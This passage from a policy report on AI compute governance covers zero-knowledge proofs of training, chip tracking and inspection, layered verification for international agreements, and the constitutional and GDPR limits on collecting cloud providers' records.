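Garg, Goel and colleagues formally defined zero-knowledge proofs of training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023). Early practical versions worked only for very simple models. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first such proof for deep learning. Kaizen followed in 2024, and VeriLoRA (2026) covers fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model.

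| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL*, 2023 | Each training update | 10 million parameters | Under a second per update |
| Kaizen, 2024 | Each training update | VGG-11, an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes per update |
| VeriLoRA, 2026 | A fine-tuning update | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds per update |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | The finished model's score | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |
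| Liu and Sharma, 2026 | Declared training updates, by repeating 1% of them | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% longer training |

These times aren't directly comparable, because the hardware and guarantees differ. Checking a zero-knowledge proof is much quicker than producing one. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer needed 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step, but a laptop could check the final proof in about a fifth of a second.

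Liu and Sharma's demonstration is the largest of these to cover ordinary training of all a model's weights. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights after every update and repeats a random 1% of the updates. At that sampling rate, it would almost always miss a single false update but would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300. In their tests, it almost always detected tampering with the training data on the scale needed to corrupt a model. They also prove mathematically that it accepts every honest record.

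The demonstration was much smaller than a frontier run. It measured the added time on two chips over 100 million tokens, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 30 million times less than the illustrative run. If the illustrative run took 19% longer, it would last 79 days instead of 66.

Their fast version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machine, and they assume the developer can't copy or alter it. That assumption may be good enough for checking the results in an academic paper, the use they had in mind, but a developer trying to avoid regulation would have far more reason to attack the program.

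No experiment has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a complete frontier training run. Baker and colleagues estimated that existing techniques would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. The illustrative run would then take some 90,000 years on the same chips.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes avoiding most of this overhead by proving only random samples. The developer would submit hashes of its data, initial weights and model design before training, and the chips would hash selected intermediate results during it. Devices on the network would independently hash the traffic between servers, so the developer couldn't invent a run. If 1% of the entries in a calculation were wrong, the chance that 4,605 random samples would miss every error would be about one in 10²⁰.

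The design suits compute thresholds particularly well because each proof would include a running total of operations, and the checker would reject any proof whose total exceeded a limit declared in advance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mainly because the chips would have to produce exactly the same result each time. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months.

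Nobody has built the system yet. The paper lists 13 open problems and describes producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass at useful scale as the riskiest. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which matter for current frontier models.

### Showing that no other run was left out

All these methods can support the claim that a reported run happened as stated, but not the claim that the developer reported all its other large runs.

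Suppose a company has 100,000 listed chips and secretly uses 16,000 of them for the illustrative run. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, as Shavit assumes, nearly all of the 16,000 will have stored at least one after 66 days. An inspector who examined 20 of the 100,000 chips at random would have a 97% chance of picking at least one of the 16,000. But if the company used unlisted chips instead, the chance would be zero, however many listed chips the inspector examined.

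The checker therefore needs a complete count of chips. Shavit proposes starting at the factories, since in 2023 fewer than two dozen in the world could make chips that were advanced enough. Monitors would count the chips there and follow them to their final owners, and a directory would record later sales and losses. The US export reports described earlier could supply only part of this directory, because they cover only some new deliveries. Chip-location checks could help keep the directory up to date.

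Inspecting chips worldwide would be a large but manageable task, according to Shavit's figures. He assumed a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Chips sold before the scheme began are a bigger problem, because many lack the necessary security features and governments may not know where they are.

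Even when the verifier knows about every chip, the developer has to account for how it used them. Shavit's scheme requires the developer to keep records of even small training runs, because a fragment of weights from one chip doesn't show how large the run was.

Some data centres also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, which produces no weights to record. Shavit would exempt some chips until there is a reliable way to recognise such work, but the scheme would then guarantee nothing about the exempted chips.

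*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* suggests a way to reduce this burden. It argues that inference is naturally compartmentalized and that frontier training can't be. A data centre could prove that all its work was compartmentalized without revealing what the work was. Reinforcement learning would be an important test of this distinction, since so much of it consists of inference.

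### Layered designs for international agreements

An agreement between rival governments would need stronger evidence than a domestic law, because a government could help its own companies hide a run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes six largely independent layers of verification, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. The design covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

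| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip did | Suppliers may be untrustworthy; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Total activity, to compare with declared jobs | Checkers need trusted chips to repeat the jobs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
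| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted communications | Third parties can't easily check it |

Each layer would have to cover four tasks: confirming that declared jobs happened as described, checking whether they followed the rules, accounting for all use of known data centres, and searching for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues note that a violator would exploit whichever task the checker did worst. A government that spent heavily on proofs of declared runs but could not find hidden data centres would gain little.

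*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* develops the second layer in more detail. Network taps would collect the evidence, and isolated computers would repeat random samples of the work. Zero-knowledge proofs are a back-up option if they become practical.

Estimates of readiness vary widely, partly because they concern different things. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined government could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. By contrast, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, even under pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technological advances, and some with existing hardware.

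The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* has the widest range of estimates for hardware that rival governments could use to check each other. The most optimistic experts it cites expected production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. The board suggests starting with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails, because more sophisticated features inside chips would take several years to develop and install widely. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that specially designed verification chips are six to ten years away.

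A domestic regulator might be able to start sooner because it could combine a developer's training records with human audits and fines for obstruction. Such a system might deter most companies even if an intelligence agency could defeat it.

Shavit identifies three ongoing costs: pausing chips for snapshots, storing checkpoints and repeating segments. He expects developers to accept an extra cost of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 2% to 10%, which would be $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. This excludes the checker's own costs. The money would be wasted if a competitor in another country could avoid the same checks.

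**Hardware security.** Verification features in chips are useful only if both sides trust the manufacturer. A government might suspect that a rival's chip company had built in a secret way to switch them off. Open designs would help, but someone would still have to confirm that the finished chips matched the published design. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem, and expect that skilled attackers could break the confidential-computing features in current chips. Developers can already use those features for less adversarial checks. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted them with Anthropic and the software organisation OpenMined to run safety tests on confidential material.

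Repeating segments of a training run requires the developer to load its weights and data onto the trusted chips, where a leak could expose the model. Zero-knowledge proofs reduce this risk but may still reveal trade secrets. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs normally hide the model and data but expose the training procedure. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would also keep the model's architecture private, although the checker could still infer the number of layers and the approximate size.

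Chip counts are also sensitive. A government might refuse to reveal where its data centres are or how much computing capacity it has because it fears that a rival would attack the centres or learn about military work. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar danger.

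## Privacy and constitutional limits on collecting cloud records

Until chips can produce proofs that governments trust, a regulator that doubts a developer's figure will mostly have to ask the compute provider. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) analyses how far the US Constitution would allow such requests. Three important court rulings in 2026 have since supported some of its conclusions and left others in dispute.

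### What each record reveals

A provider's records range from a billing address to the customer's unreleased model. The table starts with the least intrusive.

| Record | What it can reveal about people | What it can reveal about a company | Can the provider read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Names, home addresses and card numbers; where staff log in | Who owns it | Yes |
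| Usage totals | Little, unless the customer is an individual | The size and timing of its projects | Yes |
| Inferences about a job | Usually little | Whether it is training a model, and how efficiently | Partly, from measurements |
| Code, data and model | Possibly health or financial records of people who never dealt with the provider | Its most valuable secrets | Only if the customer hasn't locked it out |

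The order of the top two rows depends on who the customer is. A researcher who rents one chip would probably rather disclose the hours used than a home address. A large developer's name is no secret, but a competitor could infer from a bill for 16,000 chips over 66 days that a new model is coming. Data-protection law mainly helps the researcher, while the developer relies more on contracts and trade-secret law.

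### Encryption and providers' promises

Cloud companies encrypt data in storage and in transit between machines. But an ordinary chip has to decrypt the data before calculating with it, and whoever controls the machine could read it then. Confidential computing prevents this by having the chip set aside an isolated area that the provider's software can't read. The chip also signs a statement about which program is running there, which the customer checks before sending the decryption key to that area. The provider can still count the chips and hours used and measure power and network traffic, though it may lose some readings from inside the chip.

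Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing. Lu describes what they promise about customers' content:

- Amazon doesn't access or use content without the customer's consent, and discloses it only to comply with the law or a binding government order.
- Microsoft denies its staff access by default and responds only to valid legal process. It states that it builds no backdoors (hidden ways around encryption) and gives no government its encryption keys.
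- Google encrypts stored content by default, but its terms are less explicit about access. They let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

A cloud provider's privacy promises stop its employees from browsing through a customer's files, but they don't stop a court from ordering the provider to hand the files over. Encryption is a stronger protection if only the customer has the key, because the provider then can't hand over readable files. The provider can't protect usage totals this way because it needs them for billing.

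### When a provider acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and investigators looking for evidence of a crime normally need a warrant. The amendment restricts only the government, so it doesn't apply when a company searches its customers' files for its own reasons and passes on what it finds. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, courts treat it as a government agent, and its search must meet the same standard as a police search.

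The Supreme Court hasn't set a clear test for when a private company's search counts as a government search under the Fourth Amendment. Some appeals courts ask whether the government knew about and accepted the search, and whether the company intended to help law enforcement. Others also ask whether the government compelled the search. Most of the relevant cases concern child sexual abuse material, which online companies must report if they find it but don't have to look for. Courts have generally treated the companies' scanning as private, especially when a company had a business reason for it, such as protecting its reputation.

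Lu thinks the 2024 proposed rule for cloud providers would have been safe for the same reason, since providers only had to report training runs they knew about. A rule that ordered them to inspect training data would probably make them government agents. Providers aren't publicly known to examine customers' models, so they couldn't easily claim they would have done it anyway.

A rule requiring providers to run a workload classifier would be a harder case. The government would compel the analysis, but the provider would analyse power and traffic readings rather than the customer's files. Whether that counts as a search depends on whether customers can reasonably expect those readings to stay private.

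Even when a company searches a user's files on its own initiative, officials may not look further than the company did without a warrant. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), a case before the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, Google's software had matched 156 files in a user's account to known abuse images, and Google's staff had opened 31 of them. A detective then opened at least three of the others without a warrant. The court ruled that this search was unlawful. It upheld the conviction only because the link between the search and the evidence police found months later was too weak to justify excluding that evidence.

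Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged as a match. ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026) reports that the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require one, while the Fifth and Sixth do not. Under the stricter view, a classifier's alert might help officials get a warrant for a customer's code, but they couldn't read the code first. In *Lowers*, the Fourth Circuit rejected the district judge's finding that Google's matching was "exceedingly reliable" because the government had submitted no evidence for it. Officials would have a much weaker argument for relying on a classifier that is right 95% of the time than for relying on Google's matching.

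### Business records and stored content

People generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. This rule, the third-party doctrine, comes from Supreme Court rulings in the 1970s on bank records and dialled telephone numbers. Lu concludes that the doctrine probably also covers records of compute purchases and usage logs, which providers keep for their own business, but not encrypted content.

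In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to location records held by mobile-phone companies. It went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. The case concerned a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a crime scene. Google had given police location data and, eventually, three names. The Court held that obtaining even two hours of such data is a search, although the user had switched on the location service and Google held the records. It left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

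The ruling supports Lu's conclusion about content. The majority compared the location records with emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A developer could make the same argument about a dataset or a partly trained model on rented machines.

Lu's argument relies heavily on encryption, which some courts and commentators compare to a locked container. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like translating a text into another language, which doesn't create a right to privacy. His critics reply that an outsider can't guess a key the way they can learn a language. The 2026 rulings make this dispute less important, because the courts protected the files in *Lowers* and the location data in *Chatrie* even though Google's software could read both.

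*Chatrie* probably doesn't protect usage totals. The Supreme Court distinguished the bank and telephone rulings without overturning them. It reasoned that location records reveal far more about a person's life, and that phone users don't share them in the usual sense of wanting someone else to see them. A bill for chip-hours contains almost no information about anyone's private life, and a company that rents thousands of chips knows that the provider will count them.

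Inferences about jobs are less certain. The majority was concerned that officials could search back through a database covering everyone, and it refused to exempt small amounts of data. Stored power and traffic readings for every customer would also allow searches of the past, but they describe machines rather than people. Log-in records are closer to the Court's concern because a dated list of the IP addresses an employee used could show roughly where that person had been, although several appeals courts have found no reasonable expectation of privacy in an IP address.

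Congress added further protection through the Stored Communications Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that the Act covers cloud providers and requires investigators to obtain anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the data. Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* argues that investigators need a warrant for a chatbot user's prompts and the model's answers. The same argument might cover files that a developer uploads to a cloud provider for processing. The Act also limits what providers may disclose without an official demand, so a duty to report usage totals would need its own firm legal basis.

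### Terms of service as consent

Officials don't need a warrant if the customer has consented to the search. Cloud contracts often let the provider examine content or disclose it to the authorities, and American courts disagree about whether accepting such terms counts as consent.

In *Lowers*, Google had warned users in its policy that it might analyse content to detect illegal material. The Fourth Circuit held that this warning reduced the user's expectation of privacy but didn't eliminate it. The court compared the user to a hotel guest, who expects housekeeping to enter the room but not the police.

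Two months later, the Seventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about Dropbox, a file-storage service, in *United States v. Adam Blocker* (2026). Dropbox's terms allowed it to check files for illegal use and to disclose them for five listed purposes. The judges treated this as ordinary contractual consent. They rejected the objection that the terms said only that Dropbox "may" look, since someone who tells the police they may search a house has consented even if the police never do.

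*Chatrie* weakens the argument that people give up their privacy by using a service, but its holding doesn't settle what happens when a contract expressly permits disclosure. Blocker had until 2 October to ask for review, according to the Supreme Court's *Adam Blocker, Applicant v. United States* (2026). A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues that courts that rely on terms of service are mistaken, because a private contract can't define someone's rights against the government.

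The Seventh Circuit's view is more persuasive for large compute customers than for people storing personal photos, because a developer renting thousands of chips has lawyers who read the contract and can negotiate a narrower clause. But Lu examined the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and found none that explicitly said the provider would monitor content for law enforcement. If the government ordered providers to add such a clause, customers could reasonably argue that their consent wasn't voluntary.

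### Facts, judgements and decryption tools

Providers might also object on their own behalf that a duty to report violates the First Amendment, which protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. Courts usually accept such a duty in commercial matters if the information is purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide, and if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial government interest.

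Lu expects reports of names, payment details, dates and amounts of compute to pass this test, since providers already have the information and national security is a substantial interest. Courts might apply a much stricter test if providers had to judge whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks, because a provider may be unable to see the model and experts could disagree about the answer. The 2024 proposal was vulnerable to this stricter test because the duty to report depended partly on what a model might be capable of.

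Some reports mix fact with the provider's judgement. The number of chip-hours is a fact, but a FLOP figure depends on an assumed utilisation, and a statement that a job was "probably training" is the provider's opinion. A regulator could avoid relying on the provider's utilisation assumption by asking for chip-hours and converting them to FLOP itself. It could also ask for the raw power and traffic readings and classify the job itself, but it would then receive far more data about each customer.

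Ordering a provider to write decryption software would raise the larger question of compelled speech. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to help it get into a locked iPhone, and Apple argued that forcing it to write code was forcing it to speak. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never fully resolved the issue. Other courts have protected computer code that expresses ideas, but many distinguish it from code that only performs a function.

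Lu argues that a cloud company's encryption does both, because it carries out the company's public promises about privacy. On this view, the government could require a general backdoor only if the requirement were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks a backdoor would fail that test, because it would expose every customer to find a few, who could add their own encryption or divide up their work.

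The second part of this argument is stronger than the first. Many products carry out a promise their maker has advertised, and courts are unlikely to treat every technical standard for those products as compelled speech. But a backdoor into all customers' data would also be hard to justify under the Fourth Amendment. A backdoor might not work with confidential computing either, because the provider may need the chip's manufacturer to change the hardware or its built-in software.

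Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) also warn in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* that control through compute may be necessary but "won't be easy". Lu cites them on the constitutional problems and on a possible remedy, software on the chip that collects only what a regulator needs to check compliance. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise lawmakers to consider likely court challenges before they act, because a successful challenge could invalidate the whole measure.

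### European customers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about any living person who can be identified from it. Most details about a corporate customer, such as its name, tax number and chip-hours, are therefore not personal data. The names of its directors, account managers and beneficial owners are personal data even in a business record, as are an individual customer's usage records. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that an IP address can be personal data if a company has legal means of identifying the user, and a provider that knows which employee logged in can usually identify the user.

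A compute provider needs a legal basis for using or disclosing personal data. The obvious basis for mandatory reporting is a legal obligation, which must come from EU or national law and be proportionate to its aim. The AI Act requires developers to report their compute but doesn't require compute providers to report their customers, so routine reports by providers would need a new law. Its drafters would have to be especially careful with beneficial owners, because in 2022 the Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened registers of beneficial owners to the general public. The court found that the rule interfered too much with the owners' privacy.

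A US reporting rule could put a provider in breach of European law. Suppose a German company rents chips in Frankfurt from an American provider, and a US agency demands the name and address of the German company's owner. The provider can't use legal obligation as its basis for disclosing the data, because the obligation comes from US law. It could argue that it has a legitimate interest in obeying US law, but it would have to weigh that interest against the owner's interests.

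The provider also needs a ground for sending the data abroad. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, but the provider may still transfer the data if one of the regulation's other grounds applies. One of these is important reasons of public interest, which EU or national law must recognise. A company can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, for an unlawful transfer.

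BIS's brief 2024 reply to such worries is mostly right for a company's name and chip-hours, but not necessarily for the owner's details. Some restrictions apply even to company data. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU or national law, which could include trade secret protections.

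A US agency could reduce the conflict by collecting only the company's name and usage totals, and asking European authorities for the owner's name in particular cases, but it would then be slower to notice when several customers had the same owner.

### Designs that collect less

If the government collects less data, most of these legal problems shrink, but it will miss more training runs. Earlier sections described three ways to limit what providers report.

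| Design | What officials receive | Runs they would miss | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every customer above a threshold | Identity and usage of all large customers | Small runs, and large ones divided among providers | Collects data on many customers who have done nothing wrong |
| Report only on reasonable suspicion | Records of a few customers | Runs that look ordinary | Asks the provider for a judgement |
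| Keep records until officials request them | Nothing until they ask | Runs that nobody asks about, or asks about too late | Requires long storage of data on everyone |

With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a provider that estimated compute from the H100's peak 16-bit speed would report any customer that used more than about 28 million chip-hours. The illustrative run took about 25 million, so the provider wouldn't report it. Lowering the threshold to the EU's 10²⁵ would reduce the limit to 2.8 million chip-hours, and the run would be reported unless the developer divided it equally among ten providers. But a customer running about 1,300 chips for 90 days would also reach that limit, and many customers of that size only serve users or run simulations.

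A threshold requires little more than arithmetic from the provider, which makes it the easiest of the three designs to defend under the First Amendment. It also treats all customers alike, so a provider can't avoid reporting by deliberately not learning what they are doing.

Having cloud providers report customers only on reasonable suspicion protects ordinary customers best. It suits cases like a shell company with an unexplained source of funds, which Egan and Heim would treat as high-risk. It is much less useful for checking compute reports, because a well-known developer that trains a model openly and understates the compute it used gives its provider no reason for suspicion. A classifier with 95% accuracy would still miss about one in 20 undisguised training runs. Providers also have a commercial reason not to suspect their largest customers.

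If cloud providers keep the records until officials request them, officials can check a run that a developer has declared or an employee has reported by asking for the matching invoices. But they can't discover runs they haven't heard of, and the power and traffic readings may have been deleted by the time they ask.

A law could require longer storage, but in Europe it would have to be selective. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecommunications companies store records of everyone's calls and messages. Chip-hours reveal less than call records, so a duty to keep invoices for large jobs should be easier to justify than a duty to keep every customer's log-in history. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that hotels must have a chance to take objections to a neutral decision-maker before police inspect their guest registers, and cloud providers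 could ask for the same protection.

A regulator could combine these designs. Providers would report the company names and chip-hours of customers above a threshold. They would also keep owners' details and measurements, which officials could request in a particular case. Officials would need a warrant for code, data or models. Lu similarly recommends limiting routine reports to objective usage figures and transaction details, but acknowledges that regulators may learn less about the actual risk. Under the combined design, officials could ask a provider about a large customer's suspiciously low figure. They would still miss a run divided into parts below the threshold unless someone gave them a reason to request the records.

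## Reusing data collected for another purpose

Before asking compute providers for new reports, a regulator could look at the data companies have already given to other parts of government. Chip suppliers file export reports, data centres file energy returns, and several developers answered the Commerce Department's 2024 survey. Providers also have years of invoices. Any of these records could help check a compute report, but companies created them for other purposes, and the law often limits how they can be reused.

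### Benefits and risks

Reusing data costs less than running a new survey and saves companies from answering the same question twice. American law sometimes requires officials to look for existing data first. The U.S. Code's *§ 4555. Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, part of the Defense Production Act, lets the government demand information only after it has defined the purpose of its inquiry and made sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data.

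Reused records can also provide an independent check. A company preparing an energy return has little reason to adjust its figures to suit a compute threshold. That may change once companies learn that an AI regulator also reads the returns.

Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could use providers' records to study national trends in compute use, measure its environmental impact and look for possible breaches of reporting rules. A company might willingly supply figures for the first two purposes but be much more guarded if the same figures could lead to a fine. Each extra office that receives a copy also makes a leak more likely.

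A US energy survey shows how quickly an agency can lose companies' cooperation. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, ordered 82 Bitcoin-mining companies to report their electricity use. An industry group and the mining company Riot Platforms sued. According to Utility Dive, they argued that the agency's emergency procedure broke the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs federal data collection, and that some questions asked for proprietary data. *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024) reports that they also accused the agency of yielding to political influence.

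The EIA withdrew the survey in March and agreed to destroy the answers it had received, according to The Block's *Emergency bitcoin miner survey off the table*. The dispute was about collecting data rather than reusing it, and the settlement left the legal claims undecided. But the companies' suspicion about the survey's purpose contributed to the dispute, and data centres would have more reason for suspicion if they knew an AI regulator wanted their energy returns.

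### The purpose-limitation test

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) note that the rule does not ban all new uses. It protects people, so it covers the named contact on a cloud account but not the company's chip-hours, even if those are secret.

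An organisation can reuse personal data for a new purpose if the person consents or if a suitable EU or national law provides for it. Otherwise it has to apply the test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR, which the CNPD, Luxembourg's data-protection authority, reproduces on its website. The test has five factors: the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and the safeguards.

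The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) explains how to apply similar factors. The Working Party was an advisory body of European data-protection regulators, and its opinion concerned the directive that the GDPR later replaced. It warned against comparing only the wording of the old and new purposes, because companies would then describe their purposes ever more broadly. In its example, a shop that delivers vegetables can obviously use a customer's address every week, but it has to consider more carefully whether to give the customer's purchase history to a local butcher.

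### A request for billing records

Suppose the developer of the illustrative run is a German company that rented its 16,000 chips from a provider in Frankfurt. The provider's file contains the company's name and chip-hours, the name of the engineer who manages the account, and a log of the IP addresses she signed in from. The provider keeps her name for billing and the log for security. A regulator then asks who trained a certain large model, without citing a law that obliges the provider to answer.

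The test applies only to the engineer's data, although the provider's contract might restrict disclosure of the company's name and chip-hours.

Billing has some *link* to the regulator's purpose, since both require knowing who the customer is. The link is weaker for the log, which the provider keeps to detect intruders.

The *context* includes the engineer's relationship with the provider and what she could reasonably expect. She might expect a call about an unpaid invoice, but not that her sign-in history would go to an AI regulator. The Working Party recommends a stricter assessment when people had little choice about supplying their data, as with the engineer, who couldn't do her job without signing in.

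As for the *nature of the data*, her name and internet address are not in the GDPR's special categories, such as health or religion. But the Working Party also wanted particular care with communication and location data, and the log could show roughly where she was on certain days.

The *consequences* for her depend on what the regulator does next. She will hardly be affected if it uses her name to contact the company, but she could face questions about her employer's failure to report if it starts an investigation. The Working Party also considers whether a less harmful method would work, and here the regulator can answer its question with the company's name alone.

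*Safeguards* can partly make up for weaknesses elsewhere. The provider could withhold the log or disclose only the country of each sign-in. It could also replace the engineer's name with a code until the regulator needed to speak to her.

The GDPR doesn't assign weights to the factors, so lawyers could disagree about the result. The provider could probably justify disclosing the engineer's name as a point of contact, but would struggle to justify disclosing the full log. The safest reply would contain only the company's name and chip-hours.

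Suppose the cloud contract allows the provider to disclose account information to public authorities. The engineer's employer agreed to that clause, so it isn't her own consent. If she knew about the clause, the disclosure might surprise her less, but the provider would still have to apply the test and could still refuse the request.

A statute requiring the disclosure, though again not an American one, would replace the test if it were a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important public interest listed in the GDPR, such as public security. Legislators would have to decide in advance which details the regulator needed. A law requiring the company's name, its chip-hours and one contact would be easier to defend than one that also required sign-in logs.

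When the European Commission reuses personal data itself, it has to follow a nearly identical test, set out in Better Regulation's *Article 6 Processing for another compatible purpose*. According to the Commission, a company that wants to use its data for statistics or scientific research doesn't need to run the compatibility test. A provider could therefore use this exception to count the large training jobs it had hosted, but not to identify the engineer to a regulator.

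### Confidentiality rules for company data

Chip-hours and training plans get their protection mainly from confidentiality rules, which limit who may see the data. These differ considerably in how much sharing they allow:

| Law | Other agencies at home | Other governments | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 78 | The Commission and national authorities may exchange information | Foreign regulators with a suitable confidentiality agreement | No trade secrets or confidential business information |
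| Defense Production Act | No express rule on sharing survey answers | No express rule | Only if the president finds that secrecy harms national defence |
| US export law | Required for export enforcement; otherwise case by case | No general rule in the confidentiality provisions | Only if the Commerce Secretary finds that release is in the national interest |
| US outbound-investment law, 2025 | If important for national security | Allies and partners, on the same condition | May include anonymised data, if release is in the national security interest |

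Article 78 of the AI Act comes closest to purpose limitation for companies. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need for their work under the Act, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This makes it hard to justify giving a developer's compute figure to, for example, a tax office. Anyone may request EU documents under a separate law, but the Commission can normally refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

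The Defense Production Act protects answers that the president considers confidential or for which the company requests confidentiality. An official who wilfully discloses them faces the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully refuses to report. It is less clear whether "disclosed" includes giving the answers to another agency. A 1953 provision expressly banned most sharing of price-control data between agencies, but Congress removed it in 1992. An agency could argue that the Act allows sharing because Congress would have banned it expressly, as it did in 1953, if it had wanted to.

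Officials can share export records more widely within the government. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires them to give relevant information to agencies that enforce export controls, and allows sharing with other agencies case by case. A congressional committee responsible for the subject can also obtain the information if its chair or senior minority member requests it. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that the confidentiality rule in an earlier export law restricted disclosure to the public but not to other federal agencies.

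Other departments already have an interest in the data from the November 2026 chip rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS has said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. A supplier's report on chips sent to Malaysia, or a company's voluntary disclosure of an old rental to a Chinese customer, could therefore reach an office concerned with AI training. The law restricts who receives such information more than how they use it.

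The public has much less access. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts from disclosure confidential commercial information and information that another statute protects. In a case published by Justia, the Commerce Department refused to identify holders of export licences, partly because their names, combined with other available information, could reveal competitively significant facts. The same concern would apply to a list of large compute customers, even one that omitted amounts, because competitors could combine it with satellite images and news of chip purchases. The regulations on CustomsMobile give similar protection to export declarations held by the Census Bureau.

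The U.S. Code's *§ 4588. Exemption from disclosure* (2025), on American investment abroad, could be a model for a compute law because it lists who may receive the information. By contrast, the U.S. Code's *22 USC 6744* requires officials to share companies' chemical-weapons declarations with other federal agencies to enforce "any other law". A similar clause in a compute law would help investigators, but a developer could worry that an honest compute report would be used in an unrelated tax or environmental case.

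### The case for sharing more

Strict confidentiality can also keep a false report from being detected. Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations equally between American and European providers. Each government would see 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and neither would know from its own records that the run had exceeded 10²⁶. Under Article 78, the Commission could send its half of the data to an American agency only if the two had a suitable confidentiality agreement.

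Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 sets too high a bar for regulators, and proposes disclosure on confidential but enforceable terms instead. It objects in particular to the requirement that disclosure be "strictly necessary", a term the Act doesn't define. But Article 78 uses those words to limit what authorities may request. For an official who already has a compute figure, the duty to protect business secrets is more likely to be the obstacle.

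If governments published developers' compute figures, outsiders could also check them for errors. Epoch AI did a similar check on Colossus 2 and found far less cooling equipment than Elon Musk's announcement implied. But the published figures could help competitors, and the legal risks are greater if the register names individuals.

In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled against public ownership registers. It found that opening them to everyone was neither strictly necessary nor proportionate to the aim of fighting money laundering, according to its *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022). Ten months earlier, the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had considered public access valid, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice Advocate General validates EU law on public access*.

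Campaigners thought the court had given too little weight to the benefits of openness. Moran Harari of the Tax Justice Network argues in Tax Journal's *CJEU casts doubt on beneficial ownership registers* that the judges ignored the lessons of leaks such as the Panama Papers, in which journalists exposed the owners of offshore companies. The ruling concerned public access, but according to Mondaq, Luxembourg responded by temporarily closing its register to professionals such as banks as well.

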